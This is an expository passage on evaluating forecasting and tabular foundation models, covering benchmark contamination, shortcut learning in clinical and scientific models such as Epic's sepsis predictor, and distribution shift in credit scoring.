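Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the datasets used by 22 time-series foundation models. They found 401 datasets, of which only 6 per cent had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any of the models. For example, one Australian electricity dataset was used to pretrain Lag-Llama and Timer and to test Chronos and TimesFM zero-shot. This leaves very few datasets on which all 22 models could be compared fairly. It doesn't mean that most published scores are contaminated, since a model may have been tested on a dataset that only its rivals had trained on.

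Duplicates are also hard to find. One archive contains part of the Australian data under another name, with every value divided by 1,000. That archive and a second collection each have a dataset of car rides from the same source and year, but the archive's covers Lyft and the other covers Uber.

As an example of indirect leakage, Meyer and colleagues report a 2024 experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz on public transport in Madrid. A model forecast metro journeys without being trained on any metro data. Its mean absolute error was 439 when its training data on buses, trains and roads stopped before the test period, and 248, or 43 per cent lower, when those data also covered the test period. This is close to a worst case, because nearly all the training series rose and fell with metro journeys.

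Meyer and colleagues then tried a weaker leak. They trained a small network on 484 series, including seven stock indices, and had it forecast the American S&P 500 index through the crash of early 2020. In one version, the training data for the seven indices ended in December 2019, and in the other it continued through 2020. Up to 1 May, the version trained on the 2020 data had an average error of about 190 points, compared with 217 for the other, and it did better in eight of ten training runs. After that, the two did equally well.

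The ten runs differ only in the randomness of training, so the evidence comes from one crash and one index. The clean version's stock data also began in 2015 and contained no fall as sharp. Some of the gain may come from having seen any crash, which is legitimate learning. A third version trained on the 2008 crash would help separate that from the gain due to having seen the test crash itself.

### Auditing a model from the outside

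Someone who can't inspect the pretraining data can try to infer its contents from how the model behaves. A low error proves little, because a smooth seasonal series is easy to forecast whether or not the model has seen it. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TSFMAudit*, instead fine-tune the model briefly on the suspect dataset. They expect a model that already knows the data to improve quickly with little change to its parameters. After each round t of training they compute

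aₜ = dₜ / wₜ

where dₜ is the share by which the loss has fallen and wₜ is the distance that the parameters have moved. An easy dataset also gives a high ratio, so they run the same procedure on four reference models with no time-series pretraining. A logistic regression then turns the differences into a contamination score. To avoid false accusations, they set the threshold at the highest score that any clean dataset received during calibration.

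An audit covered Chronos, TiRex, Moirai 1, Moirai 2, TimesFM 2.0 and Kairos on 137 datasets. The best version of the audit method had a balanced accuracy of 0.60, where guessing gives 0.50, and the correlation between its classifications and the labels was 0.125. It beat every simpler method tested, but it is far too weak to determine whether a particular model had already seen the benchmark data.

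The labels are uncertain too. Li and colleagues label a dataset as contaminated only if the developer documented using it in pretraining, so a dataset used without documentation is labeled clean. Some of the audit's apparent false alarms may therefore be correct detections.

They also ran the audit on 50 datasets from a newer benchmark, TIME, which they assumed to be clean, and it flagged only 8 of 300 combinations of model and dataset. This shows that false alarms are rare, but an audit that missed most contamination would give the same result. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025), which probes language models for knowledge of public tables, acknowledges a similar limit. Its probes can detect contamination but can't rule it out, and they don't measure how much of a score contamination explains.

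### Fresh data and later data

Meyer and colleagues would let developers pretrain on any data and restrict the benchmark instead. They require test data that could not plausibly have been in any model's pretraining data, and every test observation must be later than the last pretraining observation of every model in the comparison. If one model's pretraining data run to March 2026, all the models have to be tested on data from April 2026 or later.

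TIME mainly addresses the first requirement. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) built its 98 tasks from 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used, and chose forecast horizons to suit each use. The data came from government portals, partners in industry and universities, open repositories and competitions. Among 12 foundation models, Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and TiRex did best, and newer versions consistently beat older ones. Qiao and colleagues take this as a sign of real progress, which is reasonable, since tuning to the old benchmarks would not obviously help on new data. However, a public dataset can be in a pretraining corpus even if no benchmark has used it, and a newly found series from April 2020 still reflects the lockdown, whose effects a model may have seen in other series.

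The TimesX benchmark instead uses dates to avoid testing models on data they have already seen. In *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recommend scoring each model only on data from after its knowledge cutoff. They collected 190 series with related text, such as descriptions of events, and their software can gather new data as models advance. To show why the date matters, they tested two older language models and two time-series models on 120 series of Google search volumes, using data from before and after the language models' June 2024 cutoff.

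| Model | Error before June 2024 | Error after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash (language) | 0.514 | 0.594 | about 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (language) | 0.606 | 0.681 | 12% |
| TimesFM-2.5 (time series) | 0.563 | 0.573 | 1.8% |
| Moirai-2.0 (time series) | 0.691 | 0.696 | 0.7% |

According to their documentation, the two time-series models were not trained on the test data from either period. They therefore serve as controls, and their steady errors suggest that the later period was hardly any harder. The language models probably declined mostly because their training included information from before the cutoff but not after it. The table can't show that time-series models are immune to contamination, because neither of these two was contaminated.

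A test set collected after a model was trained can still come from a domain the model saw in training. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) compared 13 methods on data from 2026. Pretrained models ranked first on five of seven groups of series, which covered Wikipedia page views, weather and air quality. On electricity, a simple statistical method called Theta ranked first, though not clearly ahead of the best pretrained models. On exchange rates, no method was distinguishable from a naive forecast.

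The largest gains were on Wikipedia page views, which make up most of the data that Google used to pretrain TimesFM. On those series the TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places ahead of the Chronos models on average, compared with 0.09 places on other series. Both families forecast the same series, so the difficulty of the series can't explain the difference. The effect is small, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi present it as an association. A hospital forecasting admissions shouldn't expect the gain that an analyst forecasting web traffic would get from this familiarity.

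They write that every model was published before January 2026, but Google released TimesFM-3 on 31 August 2026, according to van Weelie's *Google releases TimesFM-3* (2026). The later release probably matters little for the Wikipedia data, because Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)* gives November 2023 as their cutoff. Without TimesFM-3, other pretrained models would still have the lowest average errors in the same five groups.

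### Forecasts made before the outcome exists

Even a test on later data is usually run after the outcomes are known, so the testers could still adjust their settings to fit those outcomes. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), a study of the carbon intensity of Nordic electricity, distinguishes between two sets of its own forecasts. One set is tested on data from after the models' release, but the forecasts are made once the outcomes are known. The other is recorded in a separate log while most of the hours being forecast are still to come.

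Live benchmarks apply that rule to everyone. *TS-Arena* (2025) describes a platform where entrants forecast electricity demand, generation and prices, and must submit before the next value arrives, sometimes within 15 minutes. *Impermanent* (2026) does the same for activity on the software site GitHub. Neither kind of leakage is possible in such a test, but evidence builds up slowly and comes only from data that someone publishes continuously.

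*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that a live test could rank models very differently from fixed benchmarks. Chronos-2 ranked first on each of three fixed benchmarks by CRPS, which scores the whole forecast distribution. On ten live datasets, Moirai-2.0 led, while Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 ranked lowest among the foundation models.

The authors attribute the reversal largely to changing data, although contamination of the fixed benchmarks could also produce one. The results for single-number forecasts support their explanation, because TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 still ranked first and second on squared error. The reversal itself is also uncertain. In four weekly snapshots of the live CRPS rankings, the lead changed between Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and a version of TabPFN, which is hard to reconcile with the overall result.

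### Tabular models and their public benchmarks

A prior-fitted network pretrained only on artificial tables can't have memorised a benchmark's tables. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) credits TabPFN with this advantage over language models that read tables as text. All five papers it reviews on such language models used public test data, and none checked for contamination, although earlier work had shown that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised many popular tables verbatim.

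The protection weakens once developers add real tables. *Real-TabPFN* (2025) describes further pretraining on 71 real datasets. To avoid overlap with the test sets, which had at most 10,000 rows, the developers used only larger datasets for pretraining and also compared column names. *FlexTab* (2026) reports pretraining on about 300,000 public tables, which included exact copies of rows from 8 of its 158 evaluation tables. Four of those eight belong to TabArena. Exact matching misses rounded or rescaled copies, so the true number may be higher. *TabSTAR* (2025) leaves two rival models out of its comparison because their pretraining data overlapped with its benchmark.

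Benchmarks can also influence a model through its developers' decisions, even if all its pretraining tables are artificial. Suppose a developer tries forty versions of the table generator, all equally good in general, and publishes the best benchmark score. Each version's score is its true level plus some luck in how well it suits those particular datasets. If the luck has a standard deviation of half a point, the published score will be about 1.1 points above the true level on average, even though the network has never seen a test row.

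How much this happens in practice is unclear. *Beyond IID* observes that model researchers rely on standard benchmarks, which mostly contain tasks where tabular foundation models already excel. The models' weakness on large tables and unseen groups also appeared in the study's own broader collection of 142 datasets. Tuning to the standard benchmarks and the design of the table generators could both contribute to that weakness, and the study doesn't separate their effects.

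### Contamination that nobody intended

Qiao and colleagues mention both inadvertent and malicious contamination, and the inflated score looks the same in either case. Specification gaming, in the broad sense, does not require anyone to cheat. The specification here is a zero-shot score and the intended goal is good performance on unseen data, so a contaminated model can score well without achieving that goal.

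If nobody compares a model with others, its contaminated score seems to be a bad measurement rather than a case of gaming. Gaming requires something to optimise the score, but pretraining lowers the average error over an entire corpus, and the benchmark's series may be a tiny part of it.

It seems less right once people choose between models by their scores. Gemini-2.0-Flash beats TimesFM-2.5 on search volumes from before June 2024 but loses to it on later data. Anyone who picked the winner on the earlier data would have got the worse forecaster for the later period. Developers can make the same mistake while building a model. If they try several mixtures of pretraining data and keep the one with the best benchmark score, they will tend to optimise for overlap with the benchmark, even if none of them knows about the overlap.

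Earning a high score on data already seen usually isn't reward hacking, which also requires performance on the true objective to fall. Adding a benchmark's series to the pretraining data may leave forecasts of other series unchanged or even improve them slightly.

### The unknown size of the effect

GIFT-Eval provides the nearest thing to a direct measurement. It compared an existing Moirai model, whose pretraining data included a little of the test data, with a version trained on a corpus without the overlap. According to Meyer and colleagues' summary of the results, the contaminated version's percentage error was 4 points lower for the small model, 13 for the medium one and 34 for the large one. On medium-range forecasts of Seattle traffic, the large contaminated model had an error of 33 per cent and the clean one 85 per cent. But on taxi data from Shenzhen, the large contaminated model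 did worse, at 71 per cent against 60. The two versions were also trained on different corpora, so the leak may not explain the whole gap.

Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have shown a significant effect of direct leakage only in isolated cases, and that the size of indirect leakage in real foundation models is largely unknown. They expect large models to be more susceptible than their small network because large models can memorise more. That is plausible, but a leaked series is also a much smaller share of a large corpus, which could weaken the effect. To settle the question, a developer would have to run the full pretraining twice, with and without the leaked series, and compare the two models on both the benchmark and later data. Outsiders rarely have the complete corpus needed for this test.

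A bank or hospital that only wants to know whether a model suits its own data can avoid the problem by testing it on unpublished records from after the model's release.

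## Shortcut learning

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the development data, but not for the reason the user relies on. A hospital can rule out contamination by testing a model on its own new records, but the model can pass that test and still use a cue that the hospital's doctors would reject.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the shapes appeared elsewhere, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify them by position rather than shape.

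Let f* be the rule that the developers intended and f the rule that training found. The rule f relies on a shortcut if

error_dev(f) ≈ error_dev(f*) and error_new(f) > error_new(f*)

Here "dev" means held-out data collected in the same way as the training data, and "new" means data from conditions in which the intended rule still works. A random test sample, however large, can't reveal a shortcut. The definition also depends on intent, since position would be the right cue if the task were to identify which corner of the picture was occupied.

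### Overfitting, leakage and underspecification

A shortcut works on held-out data as well as on training data. This distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model learns incidental details of its training examples, such as one borrower's exact income, and does badly on held-out data.

Leakage through an input is an extreme kind of shortcut, in which a column records a consequence of the outcome. For example, a table of past loans may include fees paid to debt collectors. That column predicts default almost perfectly, but it is empty for every new applicant. Developers can prevent such leakage by removing data entered after the time of prediction. This would not have removed the position of the stars, which was already available at that time.

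In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with equally good held-out scores. Some of these models may rely on a shortcut while others don't, and which one the developer gets depends on chance.

Other shortcuts are systematic. Doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a growth they think is cancerous, and their judgement may rest on facts that a photograph doesn't show. The most accurate model of such photographs has to use the ink, so retraining would produce the same fault. This meets the earlier test for an alignment failure, because a better optimiser of the same score would rely on the ink more. In an underspecified case, the score doesn't distinguish the good models from the bad ones, so better optimisation need not make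 the fault worse.

D'Amour and colleagues demonstrated underspecification with a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. The model was a conventional recurrent network, trained only for this task on the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Doctors diagnose the injury from creatinine, a blood marker. They measure it in most patients in a routine morning panel, and order extra tests at other hours for patients who worry them. The hour of a test is therefore a clue to the doctor's concern, although the injury is about equally common at all hours.

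The researchers trained 15 versions that differed only in random seed or type of recurrent unit. All scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Scores fell and the gaps between versions widened when the researchers shifted the test records by some hours and removed blood tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Two versions that differed only in seed responded to these alterations by changing their decisions mostly for different patients and times.

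Kidney function varies over the day, so some sensitivity to the hour is legitimate. But a version of the model trained without time stamps did just as well on the ordinary test, so the hospital could have removed them without lowering measured accuracy.

### How an order reveals a doctor's suspicion

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors who suspect it order blood cultures, a lactate test, fluids and antibiotics, often before the patient meets the formal criteria. Hospital software records each order immediately, so a model that reads the record can use these orders to predict sepsis.

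Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis. Doctors order a blood culture for 40 of those 50 and for 95 of the other 950. A model that uses only this order to predict sepsis would assign a risk of 40/135, or about 30 per cent, to patients with an order and about 1 per cent to the rest.

The usual measure of such a model is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. The order alone gives

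0.8 × 0.9 + ½ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.85

This is a respectable AUROC for a model that has no information about temperature, pulse or blood pressure, but the model can identify patients only after a doctor has done so. Before doctors place their orders, it gives every patient the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. The model is a conventional penalised logistic regression. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the director described 50 input variables, including vital signs, test results and medication orders.

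*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. The study counted a score of 6 or more as an alert. At that threshold, the model flagged 18 per cent of all stays and still missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases. Only 183 of the cases it caught were patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

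Part of the disagreement with Epic was over how to label sepsis cases. A member of the research team said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

That study left open whether the model's modest success came from the patients' condition or from their doctors' behaviour. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined this question in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 hospital stays at the same centre, 4.9 per cent of which involved sepsis. They took the model's highest score before a cut-off in each stay, then repeated this with earlier cut-offs.

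| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first order that suggested suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, about 5 per cent of the model's alerts were correct, no better than flagging patients at random. The timing of orders explains why the last two rows differ so much. In 85 per cent of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. Blood cultures mattered most. The AUROC was 0.53 for predictions made before a culture order, compared with 0.61 for those made before an order for fluids.

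Early prediction is also harder for any model, because the record contains less. The median number of orders for a sepsis patient was 22 when suspicion first showed and 79 when the patient met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. This fall of 0.09 suggests that more than half of the Epic model's fall of 0.15 came from the harder task, and the rest from its use of doctors' behaviour. The division is rough because the two models differ in other ways.

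Researchers who used data from 2019 and 2020, quoted by Becker's Hospital Review, wrote that the model appeared to predict sepsis long after clinicians had recognised it and acted.

### Epic's second version

Epic started work on a replacement in February 2021, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, and released it in 2022. The new model is still a conventional one, made of boosted trees. Each hospital system can train it on its own patients, and its label follows Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still ran the old model.

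Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report those figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems and repeated the check against doctors' first orders.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before the sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before doctors acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
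| Alerts that were correct, when 60% of cases are caught | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning ahead of doctors, in hours | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

The drop is now small, and the new version beat the old one at every site. But it gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. The study left out the sepsis cases this affected, which were 10 to 30 per cent of the total.

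A silent test, in which clinicians never see the scores, gives cleaner evidence because alerts cannot prompt the orders that later count towards a sepsis label. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham. Under Sepsis-3 the AUROC was 0.89, and it did not fall when only predictions made before orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics were counted. The paper's discussion reports no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognised sepsis, but its results show that the AUROC dropped to 0.75 before the first lactate order.

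That drop may have occurred because the restriction left a sicker group of patients, who are harder to rank against one another, rather than because of a shortcut. This would also explain why a second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. Even without the restriction, the model had an AUROC of only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Much of its overall score comes from distinguishing seriously ill people from those who soon go home.

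The sepsis label creates another problem, which changing the model's inputs cannot fix. These studies count a case as sepsis only if the patient had a culture and antibiotics as well as failing organs. The label therefore depends partly on whether doctors suspected an infection, and a patient whose infection everyone missed is labelled as not having sepsis. A model can score well by predicting which patients doctors will suspect of having an infection.

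The timing of the label is also doubtful. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. A model that predicts this onset two hours ahead may therefore raise the alert five hours after clinicians would have started treatment.

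### Search terms that tracked winter

Google Flu Trends, which ran from 2008 to 2015, is an older example from forecasting. It used a simple regression to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness from how often people searched Google for certain terms. Its developers compared some 50 million common search terms with official figures and kept 45.

Many searches unrelated to flu also become more common in winter. The developers of Google Flu Trends had to discard searches about high-school basketball, whose season coincides with flu season. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) described the resulting system as part flu detector and part winter detector.

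With so many candidate terms and so few weeks of data, some terms would have matched by luck, which is overfitting. Winter terms are different because they keep matching in any ordinary held-out winter. They failed in 2009, when a new strain of flu spread in spring and the system underestimated it.

Google Flu Trends' estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. The cause of this later failure is less clear, but seasonal shortcuts don't explain it. Lazer and colleagues suspected changes that Google had made to its search engine, which could have increased flu searches without any increase in flu.

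### Planetary orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that learns to predict sequences also learns the laws behind them. They trained a small foundation model, a transformer with 109 million parameters, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun under Newton's laws. The model was trained to predict each next position, and on solar systems it had never seen, its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation.

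To find out what it had learned, they used an inductive-bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise from a few examples in one way rather than another. The probe works in three steps:

1. Choose a candidate account of the world, which assigns each input a state. In the board game Othello, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board.
2. Invent many small datasets whose labels depend only on the state, for instance by giving each board a random label of 0 or 1, and fine-tune the model on each of them.
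3. Compare its predictions m(x) and m(x′) for pairs of inputs outside those datasets.

A model that generalises by state should satisfy two conditions. Two lists of moves that lead to the same board should get the same prediction, and lists that lead to different boards should often get different ones. Averaged over the invented datasets, the two scores are

respects state = P( m(x) = m(x′) | same state )

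distinguishes state = P( m(x) ≠ m(x′) | different states )

Both are needed, because a model that always predicts 1 gets a perfect score on the first and zero on the second.

The state of a planetary system consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which vary continuously. Vafa and colleagues therefore compared the transformer with an "oracle" that received the state directly. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

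They also fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. They did this separately for five samples of solar systems, which they call galaxies.

| | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
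| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The same search applied to the oracle's predictions recovered Newton's law every time.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because the oracle was given the planets' masses and the transformer was not. The force is proportional to a planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on the planet's orbit when the sun is far heavier, so little about it can be inferred from positions. However, the missing masses can't explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance, which can be inferred from positions.

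The Othello results suggest a reason. After fine-tuning to reconstruct the board, models often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right set of legal next moves. Pretraining had rewarded them for predicting moves, and they kept the information needed to do that. The orbit model may likewise have learned only what it needed to predict the next position, which does not require a force law.

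Whether this is a shortcut depends on the user. It is a problem for an astronomer who hopes to apply the model to a new question in physics, but not for one who only wants next month's positions. Vafa and colleagues found that Othello models with better scores on the probe also transferred better to new tasks about the board. Not every network fails this way. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work by Lemos and colleagues, who recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data with an architecture modified for the purpose.

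### Drugs that stay in a ruined binding site

Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 predict a protein's shape together with the position of a small molecule bound to it. Chemists want to rely on them for drugs and proteins that nobody has studied yet, which requires the predictions to depend on how the drug and protein fit together.

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested four models on altered versions of CDK2, an enzyme that binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP. In one version, they replaced the amino acids lining the binding site with glycine, which has almost no side chain, removing most of the contacts that hold ATP in place. In another, they used phenylalanine, whose bulky rings fill the space. ATP should no longer bind as before in either version, but the models largely kept placing it in the original site, sometimes with atoms overlapping.

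This probably happened because the rest of the protein still looked like CDK2, and the training data contain many related enzymes with ATP in that position. Recognising the family is useful for natural proteins, but it is a poor guide to whether a mutation will stop a drug from working.

The test is limited because some of the altered proteins might not fold at all, and because a co-folding model has to put the molecule somewhere, since it cannot output "it doesn't bind." A wrong position would be less worrying if the model also reported low confidence in it. The experiment is good evidence that these models do not calculate the physical forces, but weaker evidence about how often they mislead chemists who work with natural proteins.

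### Patient histories and the way clinics collect them

Delphi-2M, which Shmatko and colleagues presented in 2025, is an event-sequence model that predicts the timing of more than 1,000 diseases. Its developers trained it on the health histories of about 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a British health study. They then tested it, with unchanged parameters, on 1.9 million people in Denmark, where it remained useful but was somewhat less accurate.

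The model's developers report that it learned how the records were collected as well as how diseases develop. UK Biobank combines hospital records, general practitioners' records and participants' own reports, and not every participant has all of them. A diagnosis that usually comes from one source indicates that the person has records from that source, which makes other diagnoses from the same source more likely to appear. Suppose half of the participants have linked records from their general practitioner, and 10 per cent of people in each half develop a skin complaint that only general practitioners record. The complaint will appear in 5 per cent of all histories, but in 10 per cent of those with any other entry from a general practitioner, even if the two illnesses are unrelated.

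The data also contain no deaths before the age of recruitment, because people joined the study when they were between about 40 and 70. Denmark collects its records differently, so the Danish test makes it unlikely that such patterns from data collection account for most of the model's accuracy. They can still mislead a researcher who reads the model's associations as facts about disease.

### Detecting a shortcut

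Most of these experiments change an input and observe the output. If z is the evidence that should matter and s is the suspected shortcut, a sound model satisfies

f(z, s′) ≈ f(z, s) and f(z′, s) ≠ f(z, s)

The kidney models failed the first condition because their predictions shifted when only the hour and the irrelevant tests changed. The co-folding models failed the second because their predictions stayed the same when the binding site changed. Checking either condition requires someone to suspect a particular cue in advance.

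In *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025) propose a method that needs less foresight. They study point shortcuts, in which a single moment in a series reveals its class. To create one, they added a small spike at the first time step of every training series in one class and left the test data unchanged. On GunPoint, a dataset of hand movements, accuracy fell from 90 to 49 per cent, which is about chance for two classes. The spike clearly affected 24 of the 40 datasets they tried.

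The detection method asks how strongly the loss L depends on each time step. For class c and time t,

δ(t, c) = | average of ∂L/∂xₜ over the series in class c |

score(c) = largest δ(t, c) / sum of δ(t, c) over all t

The score is low if the model uses the whole series, because the sum is spread over many steps, and approaches 1 if the model uses a single point. On GunPoint, the score for the class with the spike rose from 0.04 to 0.22. With a threshold of 0.15, the method found the planted shortcut in 19 of the 24 datasets and flagged none of the unaltered versions.

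The threshold may not carry over to other data. One unaltered dataset scored 0.146, just below the threshold, and its series have only 24 steps, so each step naturally has a larger share of the total. The method would also miss a cue spread over time, such as a slow seasonal rise. A planted spike that never varies is also easier to find than most natural shortcuts.

Ibarra and colleagues trained ResNet18, a conventional neural network, from scratch on each dataset. A time-series foundation model that classifies from labelled examples in its input might behave differently. Researchers could test this by planting the same spikes in those examples.

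### The reply that a working shortcut does no harm

A bank or hospital may not care why a cue works as long as it keeps working. Geirhos and colleagues' definition partly supports this attitude, since a rule that never fails under new conditions would not count as a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues also acknowledge that whether relying on the timing of tests causes trouble depends on how stable that timing is. For a hospital manager predicting how many intensive-care beds sepsis patients will need tomorrow, a doctor's order is excellent evidence.

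A shortcut can cause harm even without distribution shift, while the cue still predicts the label. With the first Epic model, doctors at Michigan kept ordering cultures for patients they suspected of having sepsis, and the orders remained predictive. The model failed because its users already had this information. It was meant to alert them to patients they had overlooked, but those patients had no culture orders.

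A shortcut can also work on average but fail in the cases that matter most. Search terms related to winter track flu in most years, but they fail when flu arrives out of season, which is when a health agency most needs an estimate.

### Whether scale or synthetic pretraining removes shortcuts

More data reduce overfitting because chance patterns average out, but they don't stop a model from learning a cue that is present throughout the data. A million more sepsis records from the same hospitals would only give a more precise estimate of the link between orders and sepsis. Geirhos and colleagues say that shortcut opportunities do not disappear when datasets grow by orders of magnitude. More varied data can help if they include hospitals where the cue does not reliably accompany the label.

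Prior-fitted networks can still pick up shortcuts from the user's table, even though pretraining on artificial tables doesn't expose them to real-world shortcuts. Suppose a hospital gives such a network the 1,000 patients from the earlier example, with culture orders as the only column. The correct predicted probability for a new patient with an order is about 30 per cent, and a better network gets closer to that figure. Generating the artificial tables from cause-and-effect graphs doesn't change this, because an effect of the target can be as good a predictor as a cause.

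The orbit model is also a reason for caution about synthetic data. It was trained only on simulations that followed Newton's law, with no measurement error or confounding, yet it did not generalise according to that law.

Synthetic pretraining might help more with underspecification. A prior-fitted network approximates an average over many possible explanations of the data, so a user's result depends less on which explanation a random seed selects. However, D'Amour and colleagues warn that averaging over equally accurate models isn't guaranteed to beat choosing carefully among them, since some of the averaged models rely on bad cues.

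Pretraining also makes a model's reliance on shortcuts depend partly on chance in the developer's training run. D'Amour and colleagues took five copies of the language model BERT, pretrained from different random starting points, and fine-tuned each one 20 times on the same task. Accuracy on tests designed to expose shortcuts differed systematically between the pretrained copies, and ordinary test accuracy mostly predicted it poorly. If tabular and time-series models behave the same way, every bank that downloads the same release will inherit the same weaknesses, and none of them will see the difference in the benchmark score.

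## Distribution shift between training and use

A model can fail in new conditions even if it never relied on a shortcut. Suppose a lender's model estimates applicants' risk from their income and debts, as a loan officer would. If a recession begins after the lender collected its data, an applicant may be riskier than someone with the same income and debts used to be. Income and debts are still the right things to consider, but the past loans are now a poor guide to how large the risk is. This is distribution shift. For a prior-fitted network (PFN), it means that the new rows differ from those in the context.

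### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let x stand for an applicant's details and y for the outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 for full repayment. There are two ways to split the distribution of loans into factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, define the types of shift by which factor changes. The examples here are hypothetical.

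| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x) | p(y \| x) | The lender starts advertising to students, who are as risky as earlier students were |
| Label shift | p(y) | p(x \| y) | Defaults become more common, but defaulters as a group look as they did before |
| Concept shift | p(y \| x) | p(x) | The same kinds of people apply, but a benefit that kept many of them solvent has ended |

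Real shifts often combine more than one kind of change. He and Shi, in *Prior-free Tabular Test-time Adaptation*, point out that the label proportions and the inputs may change together. Using the model also causes some shifts, as when fraudsters learn which patterns it flags and change their behavior.

### Correcting a credit score when defaults triple

Label shift is the easiest type to correct. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an applicant defaults are

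p(y=1 | x) / p(y=0 | x) = [p(x | y=1) / p(x | y=0)] × [p(y=1) / p(y=0)]

The first factor measures how much more typical the applicant's details are of defaulters than of people who repay. Label shift leaves it alone. Only the second factor changes, and it changes equally for everyone. If the default rate rises from 5 to 15 per cent, everyone's odds grow by a factor of

(0.15 / 0.85) / (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 3.35

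A borrower whom the model scored at 20 per cent had odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The new odds are 0.25 × 3.35 ≈ 0.84, which is a risk of 0.84/1.84, or about 46 per cent. A borrower scored at 2 per cent moves to 6.4 per cent. To keep refusing anyone with a risk above 10 per cent, the lender now has to refuse everyone whose old score was above 3.2 per cent.

The correction keeps borrowers in the same order, so it doesn't change the AUROC, which measures only ranking. A lender that monitors only the AUROC could therefore miss that its scores for safe borrowers are a third of what they should be.

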